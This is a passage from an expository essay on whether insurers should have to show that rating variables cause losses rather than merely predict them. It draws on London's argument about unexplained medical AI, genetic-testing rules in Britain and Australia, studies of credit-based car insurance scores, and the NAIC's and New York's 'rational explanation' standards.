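It is also unclear whether age and sex, which are among the variables insurers use most, would meet a causal requirement. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin have argued that a claim about a cause lacks a clear meaning if nobody can say what changing that cause would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists race, gender and species among the standard examples of such causes. To ask how many claims a 19-year-old man would make if he were a woman, one has to say what would change: his hormones, how people have treated him since birth, or the letter on his driving license. Each change could have a different effect. For age, it is hard to imagine making a driver 40 while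 leaving her with one year of driving experience and the eyesight of a teenager. If those change along with her age, it is not obvious that age itself caused any difference in her claims.

Other philosophers simply set a variable in an equation to a new value and see what follows, without asking how anyone could bring the change about. On that view, sex and age can be causes like any others. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge the dispute in a footnote and decide to count sex as a cause. A researcher can settle the matter that way, but a professional standard could not do so as easily, because an insurer's right to use its most familiar variables would then depend on an unresolved dispute about what "cause" means.

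Defenders of the causal requirement can reply that the difficulty is useful. A biologist can replace an obscure claim such as "being a raven causes blackness" with a claim about the genes that produce the pigment. Likewise, an insurer that says "age causes crashes" could be required to specify whether it means inexperience, slow reactions or driving at night, and then to look for ways to record those things. Under the loosest form of the requirement, the insurer could keep using age in the meantime.

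### Accuracy without a known mechanism

Knowing that something is a cause is different from knowing how it works. Doctors had plenty of evidence that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for decades before anyone understood the mechanism. So an insurer could, in principle, meet the causal requirement without knowing the mechanism. In practice, people often believe that something is a cause because they believe in a mechanism, and this has led to mistakes in medicine.

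The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not prefer a less accurate diagnostic system merely because they can explain it. The systems he was discussing use machine learning to find patterns in past cases, without any theory of disease. Critics say an expert should be able to justify a recommendation from causal principles, as a structural engineer can justify the design of a bridge. London answered that engineers can do this because they know nearly all the relevant causes, whereas doctors do not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most were based on a theory.

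Treatments based on well-understood theories have also harmed patients. For decades, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Another trial, which gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, was stopped early because more of those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying. London concluded that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing of results deserves more trust than a plausible explanation, and that choosing a less accurate system can lead to more deaths.

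He attached a condition to this conclusion: people should use a system only for the task on which it has been tested. His main example was a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network's ranking was correct for patients who received the usual treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have killed people, because patients with asthma would have lost that intensive care.

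Insurers could probably learn most from London's distinction between predicting and intervening. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs only a good forecast, which can rely on markers that don't cause claims, but an insurer that wants to reduce claims needs to know what causes them. Pricing falls between the two because it relies on a forecast but also changes what customers buy and how they behave.

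One reply to London is that a prediction helps a patient only if her doctor acts on it sensibly, and a doctor who cannot tell what a system is responding to may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. The system that is most accurate on paper might then lead to worse treatment. Another reply is that test results show how well a system works only under the conditions in which it was tested. London's proposals partly answer this, since he wanted developers to test systems on data from varied settings and to keep checking them in use. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against letting unexplained systems act on their own in medicine, but not against every use of them.

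The argument that accuracy serves the person being judged is much weaker for insurance pricing than for medical diagnosis, a further difference that London did not need to consider. A patient and her doctor both want the diagnosis to be right, but a customer whose premium goes up gains little from an accurate forecast, except indirectly because it helps keep the insurer solvent.

### Recent causal methods in insurance pricing

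Researchers have begun to give actuaries better tools for causal questions, often to stop models from using permitted facts as stand-ins for forbidden ones. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) sets out a causal graph for insurance pricing, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An actuary who uses such a graph has to state which variables she takes to be causes, and other people can challenge particular arrows.

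She usually cannot tell from her claims data what causes what. In the loyalty-card example, drivers who cover long distances might have picked up the card because they buy a lot of fuel, or the card's discounts might have encouraged its holders to drive more. Both explanations fit the table of 3,000 drivers, but if a scheme gave everybody a card, claims would stay at 7 percent under the first and rise under the second. She needs outside knowledge or a suitable experiment to choose between them.

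Insurers can sometimes find such an experiment in their own records. *Loss of earning capacity in Denmark* (2025) considers an insurer that offers a prevention program only to people whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. People just above the threshold are much like people just below it, so a sudden difference in their later claims would show the program's effect. Such evidence is scarce for rating variables like age and occupation because insurers don't control them as they control entry to a program.

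*A Scalable toolbox* (2025), a Casualty Actuarial Society working paper, treats causality as one of three separate dimensions of fair pricing. The other two are actuarial fairness and what it calls solidarity, which brings the premiums of protected groups closer together. The later version, *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026), warns that machine-learning models detect associations very well but can learn spurious or unwanted ones. Separating the dimensions is sensible because they can conflict. In the original loyalty-card example, using the card brings prices closer to expected losses than a flat price would, even though the card does not cause losses.

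*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports that no major regulation explicitly required insurers to prove a causal justification for their risk factors. It predicts that a causal standard would need new methods and meet substantial resistance from the industry.

### Genetic tests and causes that insurers may not use

Even perfect proof that a fact is a cause would not settle whether an insurer may use it, and genetic tests in life insurance are the clearest example. Few rating variables are more clearly causes than the single faulty gene behind Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder whose symptoms usually begin in middle age and lead to death 15 to 20 years later. A person with one affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the gene, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics charity. Barring a medical breakthrough, everyone who tests positive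 will develop the disease, according to HDBuzz, a website about Huntington's research.

Britain set up a Genetics and Insurance Committee to decide which tests insurers could use. Clinica's *UK genetics and insurance committee established* reported that the committee would judge each test's application to a particular condition, its reliability and its relevance to insurance. In practice, the committee asked about three kinds of relevance:

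- *Technical relevance*: does the test accurately detect the genetic change?
- *Clinical relevance*: does a positive result have implications for the person's health?
- *Actuarial relevance*: do those implications alter the chance of a claim on the kind of policy in question?

These tests are stricter than a demand for correlation, because a gene with no known bearing on health would fail the clinical test even if it predicted insurance claims. They come fairly close to the causal requirement, but they do not address whether it is fair to charge someone more for a gene she inherited.

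In October 2000, the Genetics and Insurance Committee (2000) approved the Huntington's tests for life insurance. Its chairman, John Durant, said the evidence showed they were reliable, Insurance Journal reported, but the approval intensified the controversy. The Scientist's *The first test* described fears of a "genetic underclass" unable to get cover, and a warning from the National Consumer Council that people might avoid tests that could lead to early treatment. These critics objected to what would happen to people if insurers acted on the science, and could do so without disputing the science itself.

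British insurers soon accepted tighter limits. Britain still relies largely on a voluntary code of practice, as the Progress Educational Trust noted in 2026. Under the code that the government and the Association of British Insurers published in 2018, insurers may ask for the result of only one predictive test, the one for Huntington's disease, and only when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life cover.

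Australia has gone further. Its Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) applies to decisions that life insurers make from 8 October 2026. When they assess a person's risk, they may not ask for or use genetic test results, or use the fact that she has taken a test or plans to. An insurer breaks the law even if the result made no difference to its assessment. Cueto (2026), in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, put the maximum penalty at A$1.65 million. The Act also declares this kind of discrimination unreasonable, so insurers cannot use the reasonable-data defense in Australia's disability law. Supporters argued mainly on medical grounds. LSJ's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers* reported their hope that people would join research and take tests without fearing how insurers might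 use the results.

The Act lets insurers use the name of any disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a blood relative. An insurer may therefore count a father's Huntington's disease against his daughter, though it may not use her own genetic test result. The father's illness is a marker of a gene they may share, not a cause of illness in her. The law thus lets insurers use the marker but not a test for the cause, which is the reverse of what the causal requirement would recommend.

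The daughter can avoid the family-history price if she has tested negative, because the Act allows an insurer to use a result that she volunteers, with her written consent, as long as it does not disadvantage her. That exception could raise the price for others. Suppose that 100 young applicants each have a parent with the disease, so that about 50 carry the gene. If 20 of those without it volunteer their results, about 50 of the remaining 80 are carriers, and the average risk in that group rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. An insurer that set the family-history price from the group's actual losses would then have reason to raise it, including for the 30 people who do not carry the gene but have chosen not to be tested or not to disclose their results.

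## Credit history in car insurance as a test case

Many life insurers are not allowed to consider the gene for Huntington's disease, even though it is a proven cause of the illness. American car insurers, by contrast, widely use credit history because it predicts claims well, although nobody has established why it does. Paying a credit card bill late does not directly damage a car. Regulators and lawmakers have argued since the 1990s about whether the statistics are enough to justify using credit history, and their arguments show what people want when they ask for a cause.

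### What the score contains

A *credit-based insurance score* is a number that insurers compute from a person's credit record and use to predict claims. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report that Congress ordered, lists the usual factors: late payments and bankruptcies, how close the person is to her credit limits, how often she has applied for new credit, how old her accounts are, and what kinds of loans she has.

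A lender's credit score draws on much of the same information as an insurance score, but it predicts whether a borrower will repay. Insurers use the insurance score to predict claims, not whether a customer will pay her premiums. To build an insurance score, a developer takes a large set of past policies, looks up each customer's credit record as it stood when the policy began, and finds the weights that best predict the claims that followed. The same late payment can therefore count differently in the two scores.

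Most companies keep their formulas secret, but the commission built its own score and described it. From 180 facts in the credit record, it chose the 15 that best predicted claims, and six of those concerned late or missed payments. Each fact has a factor, and the factors are multiplied together to produce the score, much as insurers multiply factors to set prices.

The data company Fair Isaac sold the first modern credit-based score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. By 2007, all fifteen of the largest American car insurers used such scores. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004) found that nearly 10 percent of car policyholders saw their price rise or fall by more than 40 percent as insurers began using credit information or relied on it more. Complaints to the department about credit rose from 40 in 2000 to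 more than 600 in 2002.

### How well the scores predict claims

The Texas study used about 2 million car and home policies, most of them issued in 2001, from six groups of insurers. It found that drivers with worse scores cost more to insure, mainly because they made more claims. But young drivers tend to have low scores, so the score might only have reflected a driver's age, which insurers already knew.

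Jose Montemayor, the Texas insurance commissioner, suspected that the scores added little of their own and served as a surrogate for a factor that insurers could not lawfully use, in which case he could have banned them. The second report, from the Texas Department of Insurance (2005), did not support his suspicion. The department's statisticians fitted generalized linear models that included territory, driving record, age, and a class based on age, sex, marital status and use of the car. Even with these factors included, the score predicted how often people claimed for every insurer they studied. The tenth of policyholders with the worst scores typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claims costs of the tenth with the best. In car liability insurance, the score was about as useful as territory or driving record, and only the driver's class was consistently more useful.

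The Federal Trade Commission obtained data on policies in force in 2000 and 2001 from five companies that together held 27 percent of the national car insurance market. It looked at four kinds of cover, including property damage liability, which pays for damage a driver does to other people's property. For this cover, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the worst-scoring tenth as on the best-scoring tenth, and 1.7 times as much after the commission adjusted for other rating variables. As in Texas, the difference came mostly from the number of claims. But the worst-scoring tenth made 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, so the great majority of these drivers made none.

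The five companies had already supplied the same data for a study that insurance trade groups commissioned, which gave critics a reason for caution. The commission therefore checked the results against an industry-wide database of claims. The pattern was broadly similar for the same year, but in the following six months it was much flatter for collision cover and somewhat flatter for property damage. The scores may lose some of their predictive power as they age, which matters to anyone who doubts that an unexplained correlation will last.

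These data are now 25 years old, but the correlation they show is no longer in serious doubt. *Insurers say data shows low credit scores predict risky driver behaviors*, an article on the website of the consumer group United Policyholders, reports that the NAIC, the state regulators' association, found in 2020 that drivers with the lowest scores had the greatest losses. It also reports that insurers cite a similar 2016 finding by Vermont's regulator.

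### Differences by race and income

Average credit scores also differ by race and, less clearly, by income, which is a separate issue from whether the scores predict claims. The Texas insurance department could study these differences unusually well because it matched policyholders to the race recorded in state public-safety files and used a list of surnames to identify Hispanic policyholders. Black policyholders' average scores were roughly 10 to 35 percent worse than white policyholders', depending on the insurer, and Hispanic policyholders' were 5 to 25 percent worse. For income, the department had only the median of each ZIP code, and in about half of its data sets income made very little difference.

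The Federal Trade Commission found that 26 percent of African Americans were in the worst-scoring tenth nationally and only 3 percent were in the best. Differences in age, sex and neighborhood income explained little of this gap. The commission then estimated how using scores changed each group's predicted claims costs, which it took as a guide to premiums.

| Group | Percentile of the group's median score | Change in predicted cost when insurers use scores | The same change, with controls for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income |
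|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 23rd | +10% | +8.9% |
| Hispanics | 32nd | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | 54th | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asians | 52nd | −4.9% | −4.8% |

The last column tests whether the score works as a *proxy*, a variable that predicts partly or wholly because it carries information about another trait. If average claims and scores both differ by race, and the model leaves out race, the score's estimated effect will include some of the racial difference in claims. Once the model includes race, the score keeps only the predictive power it has among people of the same race. For African Americans, the increase fell from 10 to 8.9 percent, so only about 1.1 percentage points came from the score acting as a proxy. The scores also predicted claims within each racial group, which they could not do if they carried information only about race.

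This is good evidence against Montemayor's original suspicion, but African American drivers as a group would face the same 10 percent increase whether or not the score is a proxy. The commission also tried to build a score that predicted claims equally well and narrowed the gaps between groups, but failed. When it added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model it used to choose the score's 15 facts, 13 of them stayed the same.

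### Explanations for the link

Insurers' favored explanation for the link between credit scores and claims is carefulness. Someone who pays bills on time may also brake early and service her car. Research in behavioral economics gives this some support, since people who take risks in one part of life are often willing to take them in others. But it does not show how much of the link is due to carefulness.

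*Biological and Psychobehavioral Correlates of Credit Scores and Automobile Insurance Losses* (Brockett and Golden, 2007) proposes a deeper explanation of why credit scores predict insurance losses. Brockett and Golden reviewed studies of risky drivers and of people who take financial risks, and found that both groups shared certain biological and psychological traits, such as a taste for intense sensations. A poor score would then indicate a personality that also leads to crashes. According to Insurance Journal, Golden told actuaries that biochemistry influences personality.

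As the Federal Trade Commission noted, many of these studies looked at only one kind of risk-taking, so the argument has to combine findings about separate groups of people. Even if sensation-seeking were modestly correlated with both poor credit and claims, that would produce only a weak correlation between credit and claims. For example, if both correlations were 0.3 and nothing else connected credit with claims, the correlation between them would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure personality, credit and claims in the same drivers.

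Other explanations concern a driver's circumstances. Money troubles may cause stress, which may make people less attentive at the wheel. This is plausible, but the commission had no data to test it.

People who are short of cash may also claim for small repairs that richer drivers would pay for themselves. If this were the main explanation, low-scoring drivers should make smaller claims on average. But the commission found that average claim size hardly varied with the score for three of the four kinds of cover, the exception being cover for theft, fire and similar losses. The explanation also fits property damage liability poorly, because the other driver usually starts the claim. Drivers with savings can still settle privately, though, so willingness to claim may account for part of the link.

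Low-scoring drivers may drive more, perhaps because more people share each car. The credit score would then stand in for mileage, like the fuel-station loyalty card in the earlier example, and an insurer that recorded mileage accurately would gain much less from the score. The commission described this idea but could not test it.

The commission tested one explanation, that people with low scores spend less on maintaining their cars. If so, the score should matter much less for new cars, which have had little time to develop faults. Among the newest cars, the worst-scoring tenth of customers were 1.68 times as risky as the best-scoring tenth, compared with 1.64 times for middle-aged cars and 1.81 times for the oldest. Poor maintenance can therefore explain only a small part of the link. The commission concluded that it could not say which of the other explanations, if any, was right.

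Critics thought this should have changed its verdict. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and its allies replied that if insurers need not demonstrate a connection, they could set prices by hair color. A rule that requires only prediction would allow this if hair color predicted claims, just as it would allow upholstery color.

### Why proof of prediction did not end the argument

In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied how American policymakers argued about the scores. She read more than 6,600 pages of documents and listened to 28 hours of recordings, including hearings in several states, five congressional hearings and decades of NAIC minutes. She also interviewed legislators who had helped write a model law. Car insurance interested her because actuarial fairness is well established there. If prediction alone could justify a price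 in any industry, it should have done so in this one.

At the NAIC's first hearing on the subject, in 1995, regulators doubted that the scores predicted losses. Within a few years most accepted that the scores did, but they kept asking why. Insurers resented the question, and one of the main trade associations withdrew its support when the NAIC added a section on spurious correlation and causes to a draft paper in 1996. At a hearing in Florida in 2009, an actuary who had co-written an industry-funded study objected that no rating variable would pass a test of causation, since past speeding tickets do not cause future accidents either.

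He was responding to a demand for statistical proof of a cause, which Kiviat found that policymakers rarely made. They wanted a believable account of how a low score and an insurance claim come about, so that they could decide who was to blame. In her terms, they were judging *moral deservingness*, or whether a person's own conduct made it right for that person to pay more.

Whether policymakers thought the correlation was fair to use depended on how it was explained. Many thought irresponsible people deserved a higher premium if they both missed payments and ran red lights, but policymakers were much less willing to charge poor people more for both missing payments and claiming for every dent. Arkansas's insurance commissioner pointed out in 2009 that brokers advise well-off customers not to claim for damage of $400 to $700, while someone on the minimum wage has to claim. The following year,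 a congressman asked industry witnesses whether the scores predicted accidents or only claims, and had trouble getting a clear answer. An insurer doesn't need to know this to set prices, because it pays for claims whatever the reason for them.

Policymakers also asked how people came to have low scores. Illness, divorce, redundancy or a lender's failure to report what a customer owed could ruin a careful person's credit. A Michigan legislator complained that his grandparents would pay more because they had always used cash, which he considered a virtue. Some regulators argued that low scores among minorities reflected predatory lending and exclusion from ordinary credit, so higher premiums would penalize people for wrongs done to them.

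Kiviat relied on public statements, so she can show which arguments people thought would persuade others, but not what privately motivated them. Her account does fit how regulators have treated devices that record how people drive. They have barely questioned these devices, although the devices are far more intrusive than credit history, and she suggests this is because everyone accepts that dangerous drivers should pay more. A national survey in Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* found that ordinary Americans also draw strong moral distinctions between kinds of data they have been told are predictive.

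### Exceptions, limits and bans

Most states responded by keeping the scores and correcting them for people who seemed blameless. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, wrote a model law that 29 states adopted in whole or in part. It lists "extraordinary life circumstances" in which an insurer should make an exception:

- a disaster that the state or federal government has declared
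- serious illness or injury, to the customer or a close relative
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce, or the interruption of alimony or support payments
- identity theft
- losing a job involuntarily for three months or more
- military deployment overseas

Lack of control does not explain the whole list, since people choose to divorce and to join the armed forces. Lawmakers did not think these choices should make people pay more for car insurance, and the same reasoning shaped the rules on credit applications. A person who applies to four mortgage lenders in a month is shopping sensibly, so the model law counts the four inquiries as one.

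Lawmakers found it much harder to make exceptions for broad disadvantages such as poverty or discrimination, which people cannot document with a letter from an employer. The model law's drafters discussed the effect on minorities and people with low incomes and decided not to address it. Many states forbid scores that include race or income, but insurers said they did not collect that information anyway.

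Outright bans are rare. In 2006, according to the Federal Trade Commission, Hawaii banned the use of credit information in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts did so in effect through their control of insurance rates. New Jersey had dropped its ban. Maryland barred car insurers from using credit history for existing customers, and Oregon barred them from using it to raise those customers' rates. Kiviat reported in 2019 that every state limited the scores in some way and that four banned them. She says bans are rare because people with high scores lose their discounts when people with low scores stop paying more. Insurers spent $5 million making this point when Oregon voted on a ban in 2006. Politicians would readily say that people did not deserve high premiums for being unlucky, but hardly any would call low premiums undeserved when they came from good luck.

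Washington State is an example of how a ban on credit-based insurance scores can fail. Its regulators had already annoyed insurers by demanding the full formulas behind the scores, which the companies selling the scores treat as trade secrets. *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that defends the scores, warned that such demands could disrupt a market in which credit data had let insurers cover nearly everyone. Federal Trade Commission figures are evidence against the claim that credit data expanded coverage. Between 1996 and 2003, the share of drivers who had to rely on state-run insurance programs changed in almost the same way in states that allowed the scores and states that did not.

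In 2021, the state's insurance commissioner temporarily prohibited insurers from using credit history for some personal policies because the pandemic had disrupted credit reporting. Watkins (2021), an actuary working for a trade association of mutual insurers, replied that a federal relief law had largely protected people's scores. She added that the ban would mostly benefit people whose scores were low before the pandemic, and would hurt many older drivers, who tend to have good scores and make fewer claims. Her first point is a strong objection to the commissioner's stated reason, but someone who thought the scores had always been unfair could accept it and still support the ban. A state judge overturned the ban in August 2022.

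### What knowing the cause would change

Whether the exceptions for job loss and illness make prices less accurate depends on why credit predicts claims. Suppose that 100 drivers with low scores have an average expected loss of 800, that drivers with high scores have an average of 400, and that 20 of the 100 have low scores only because they lost their jobs. If carelessness explains the link between credit and claims, those 20 may be as careful as drivers with high scores. They would then cost the insurer 400 each and the other 80 would cost 900 each, so exempting the 20 would let the insurer price both groups more accurately. If stress or a shortage of cash explains the link, the 20 may cost 800 each, like the rest. Charging them 400 would then leave other customers to cover the remaining 8,000. Lawmakers may still think that subsidy is worthwhile, but they passed the exceptions without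 knowing whether they were creating one.

The explanations also have different implications. If mileage explains the link, insurers should find a way to record mileage. If carelessness does, a device in the car would measure it more directly, without penalizing careful drivers who have bad credit. If Brockett and Golden are right, the scores are harder to justify morally, because people have little control over their biochemistry. Insurers have little reason to find out which explanation is correct, since competition rewards them only for the prediction.

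Requiring a causal explanation can also make regulators too lenient. Many policymakers were satisfied with a story about irresponsible people, although nobody had shown that it was correct. The NAIC's later test of "rational explanation" might allow a regulator to accept any plausible explanation. Such a regulator could approve a variable because its explanation flatters people who already pay less. A better approach may be to test explanations, as the Federal Trade Commission did with car maintenance. It worked out what the claims data should look like if the explanation were true, then checked the data. An insurer could test mileage as an explanation by adding reliable odometer readings to its model and measuring how much the effect of credit shrinks.

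## Rational explanation as a middle standard

After years of asking why credit scores predict claims, state insurance regulators described what would count as an answer in the NAIC's 2020 white paper on predictive models. They said a *rational explanation* should be plausible, clear to a layperson, and connect the variable with real-world circumstances or behavior that contribute to losses. It doesn't have to prove cause, but it should give enough confidence that the choice of variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary".

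The regulators used the first two words to restore the requirement that American actuaries had set in 1980 and dropped in 2005, and they added "arbitrary".

The NAIC's standard falls between correlation and cause. Driver's age passes easily. So does the fuel-station loyalty card in the earlier example, because it is easy to see why people who buy a lot of fuel might have more accidents. Upholstery color fails, but it would pass if someone came up with a plausible explanation linking it to accidents, because the NAIC did not ask insurers for evidence that their explanations are true.

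### What regulators ask insurers for

The white paper mainly covers car and home insurance. The NAIC offered it as guidance and said nothing in it could change a state's legal standards. An appendix lists the information a reviewer might want. Reviewers need the level 1 items before they can begin, and they typically request level 4 items only if they have serious concerns. Three of the items involve a rational explanation or a rational relationship.

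| Item | What the reviewer should obtain | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A.4.b | The insurer's process for checking its data, including the data's rational relationship to the quantity it predicts | 2 |
| C.2.a | An account of how each rating variable relates to the risk of loss | 2 |
| B.3.d | A rational explanation of why an increase in each predictor should raise or lower losses | 3 |

To illustrate item A.4.b, the NAIC imagined an insurer that uses figures on murder or theft to predict wind damage, and said the insurer should give a rational explanation for this choice. The insurer might answer that houses in high-crime districts tend to have older roofs. A layperson can follow that explanation, and the NAIC's definition does not require the insurer to provide any data about roofs.

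Item B.3.d is the most demanding of the three. The explanation should go beyond showing a correlation, and the insurer may discuss possible causes, though the NAIC considered proof of cause "neither practical nor expected". Insurers had long complained that no rating variable would pass a test of causation, and the NAIC largely accepted their point with this wording. But a level 3 item matters only if a reviewer still has concerns after seeing the more basic information. An insurer with no explanation may face greater scrutiny, but the NAIC did not make a rational explanation a condition of approval.

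The items are also not fully consistent with each other. Under C.2.a, the insurer should discuss how each variable relates to consumer behavior that leads to a difference in risk. A house in a hail-prone county, though, costs more to insure regardless of how its owner behaves. The NAIC's general definition covers this case because it includes circumstances as well as behavior, but a reviewer who relied on C.2.a alone might find an explanation based on location inadequate.

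It is also unclear how detailed an insurer's explanation of its model must be. The NAIC told reviewers to examine a credit score in the same way as the main model. A story about careful people may be enough to explain the score as a whole, but a reviewer who followed this advice would also want to know why each fact in the score should predict higher or lower claims. The Federal Trade Commission's score contained 15 such facts. Some insurers also use principal component analysis to combine many correlated facts about a neighborhood into a few new variables. These variables can be useful predictors, but a mixture of dozens of census figures has no everyday name, which makes it hard to explain plausibly why it should predict claims.

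### Two purposes for one explanation

The NAIC gave two reasons for wanting explanations. A regulator who has approved a variable can use the explanation to answer consumers, legislators or journalists who challenge the variable. An explanation can also make the regulator more confident that a correlation is not spurious, temporary or confined to the data the insurer analyzed.

An explanation that satisfies a legislator may not show that a correlation will last, and one that shows this may not satisfy the legislator. The legislator has to understand the explanation and be willing to believe it. Showing that the correlation will last requires a true explanation, which may be too technical for most people to follow. Brockett and Golden's theory that biochemistry links bad credit to bad driving would be hard to explain at a public hearing even if it were correct. "Careless people are careless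 about everything" is easy to explain, but nobody has established how much of the link it accounts for.

The first purpose still has some merit, since outsiders can challenge an insurer's reason once it is stated in ordinary language. Because Arkansas's insurance commissioner was arguing about explanations as well as coefficients, she could point out that poorer drivers claim for small dents. A customer who receives only a statistical table has much less to challenge.

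The NAIC left the harder questions open. It listed subjects on which regulators might need guidance, including the importance of causality versus correlation under Standard No. 12, the dangers of searching data for patterns, and what to do when a regulator wants "a causal or rational explanation" for a correlation and its direction. It had defined the term and told reviewers when to ask for an explanation, but not how to judge one. Each state decides how to apply the guidance, and the NAIC acknowledged that many state insurance departments have no actuaries on staff, so the same explanation could satisfy a reviewer in one state and not in another.

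### The proposed revision of Standard No. 12

The Actuarial Standards Board then used the term in a draft revision of Standard No. 12, which it approved in September 2023 and published for comment the following January. Under section 3.2.3 of the draft, an actuary should have a rational explanation that the relationship between a characteristic and the losses is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary. As in the 2005 standard, she does not have to demonstrate that the characteristic causes the losses.

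This would extend the idea much further. A state reviewer may never reach a level 3 question, but an actuary would need an explanation for every characteristic she selected, and the standard applies to life and health insurance as well as to car and home insurance.

The draft's details are weaker. The board removed the 2005 wording under which actuaries demonstrate a relationship by showing that actual or reasonably anticipated experience varies with the characteristic. It also proposed letting actuaries rely on professional judgment when they lack clear evidence of a consistent relationship. Other sections would still require them to use appropriate data and models. But read literally, section 3.2.3 would favor an actuary with a good explanation and weak data over one with strong data and no explanation.

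The actuary also would not have to show anyone her explanation. The draft requires her to disclose in a report the characteristics she selected, but not her explanations for them, and it says she should "consider" keeping documentation. If she kept an explanation to herself, a regulator could not use it to answer a challenge, and nobody else could check it.

Amy Angell, a vice president of the American Academy of Actuaries, sent the board comments on behalf of the Academy's Casualty Practice Council, which deals with property and liability insurance. The council conceded that the idea of a rational explanation has intuitive appeal but considered it subjective in practice. It warned of *availability bias*, which is trusting whatever comes easily to mind, and *confirmation bias*, which is noticing evidence for what one already believes. The council wanted actuaries to justify characteristics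 mainly by their relationship with anticipated experience, "not with rhetoric or personal opinions". It thought it would be onerous to prove that a relationship is *not* obscure or arbitrary. It also argued that the board should not borrow a regulators' term until actuaries commonly used it or law or regulatory guidance defined it.

The council suggested restoring the 2005 test with "plausible" in place of "rational". Under this wording, an actuary without clear evidence could still use her judgment to select plausible characteristics that she could explain. The council said plausibility could rest on common sense or on basic evidence "such as historical correlations in the data".

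The council's criticism of "rational" is stronger than its case for "plausible" as the alternative. Availability and confirmation bias will affect people's judgments of whether an explanation is plausible as much as their judgments of whether it is rational, and the NAIC's definition of a rational explanation begins with the word "plausible". If a historical correlation is enough to make a relationship plausible, then any variable that passes the statistical test already qualifies, and the new word adds nothing to the 2005 standard. The council may have wanted that result. Its better suggestion was to restore the reference to experience, so that actuaries could not substitute an explanation for data.

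Not all actuaries shared the council's worry. In May 2024, a committee of the American Academy of Actuaries that works on insurers' overall risk management commented on the same section and raised no objection to "rational explanation". It proposed a new section on machine learning, under which actuaries would use their judgment to make sure the relationships they found were appropriate.

The Actuarial Standards Board had not adopted the revision by mid-2026, two years after the deadline for comments, and still listed it as an exposure draft. A task force was still working on it during 2025, according to the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

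### New York's "logical relationship"

In January 2024, New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, proposed guidance with a similar test for insurers that use artificial intelligence or external consumer data, meaning information beyond what insurers have traditionally used. Insurers would have to explain an "intuitive, logical relationship" between the data and a person's risk. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the proposal went further than the existing guidance from the NAIC and Colorado, partly because it would require this kind of qualitative testing.

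In March, three practice councils of the American Academy of Actuaries suggested to the department that it might use or refer to the NAIC's definition of a rational explanation as another way to describe the relationship it wanted. By the beginning of May, one of the three, the Casualty Practice Council, was telling the Actuarial Standards Board that the term was too subjective for a professional standard. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator that has already chosen the phrase "intuitive, logical relationship" would make it clearer by borrowing a published definition, and a professional body can still decline to bind its members to that definition. But if biased judgment makes the term unsuitable for actuaries, it is hard to see why state officials would apply it better.

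The department issued its final guidance in July 2024, having dropped the word "intuitive". Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) reports that an insurer must be able to explain how its system operates and the logical relationship between the external data and an individual's risk.

Requiring a rational explanation is probably better than requiring an intuitive relationship, because true relationships can be surprising. For example, a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, which seems logical only once a doctor mentions that these patients received intensive care. People relying on intuition would have rejected the finding, but if they had looked for an explanation, they could have discovered the intensive care.

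*NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that insurers in New York should be able to show a relationship that is statistically significant, rational and not unfairly discriminatory. The state's Department of Financial Services thus asked for an explanation in addition to statistical evidence, whereas the Actuarial Standards Board's draft came close to substituting one for the other. The department left insurers to choose statistical thresholds that suit the product.

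A circular letter tells insurers how the department reads existing New York law and often signals what it will enforce, but it does not change the law. Debevoise notes that courts have given such readings some deference. It may also be unclear whether the letter covers credit-based scores, the variable people have argued about most. The Academy's casualty committee pointed out that insurers have used these scores for decades and that many people would call them traditional. The final definition of external data still refers to "traditional" underwriting, and its list of exclusions includes driving records and prescription data but not credit.

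### Is a plausible story evidence?

The NAIC hoped that an explanation would make regulators more confident that a correlation was real. But an explanation is weaker evidence the more often people can find one for a correlation that is not real.

Suppose an actuary tests the 200 worthless variables from the earlier example together with 10 that are truly related to losses. About 10 of the worthless ones will pass by chance, and suppose all 10 real ones pass too. She now has 20 variables that look useful, and each has an even chance of being real. She then looks for a plausible story about each one. If she can find stories for 90 percent of the real links and 70 percent of the spurious ones, the chance that a variable with a story is real is:

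0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

Sixteen of her 20 variables have stories, but seven of those 16 are worthless. Keeping only the variables with stories raises the share that are useful from 50 percent to 56 percent.

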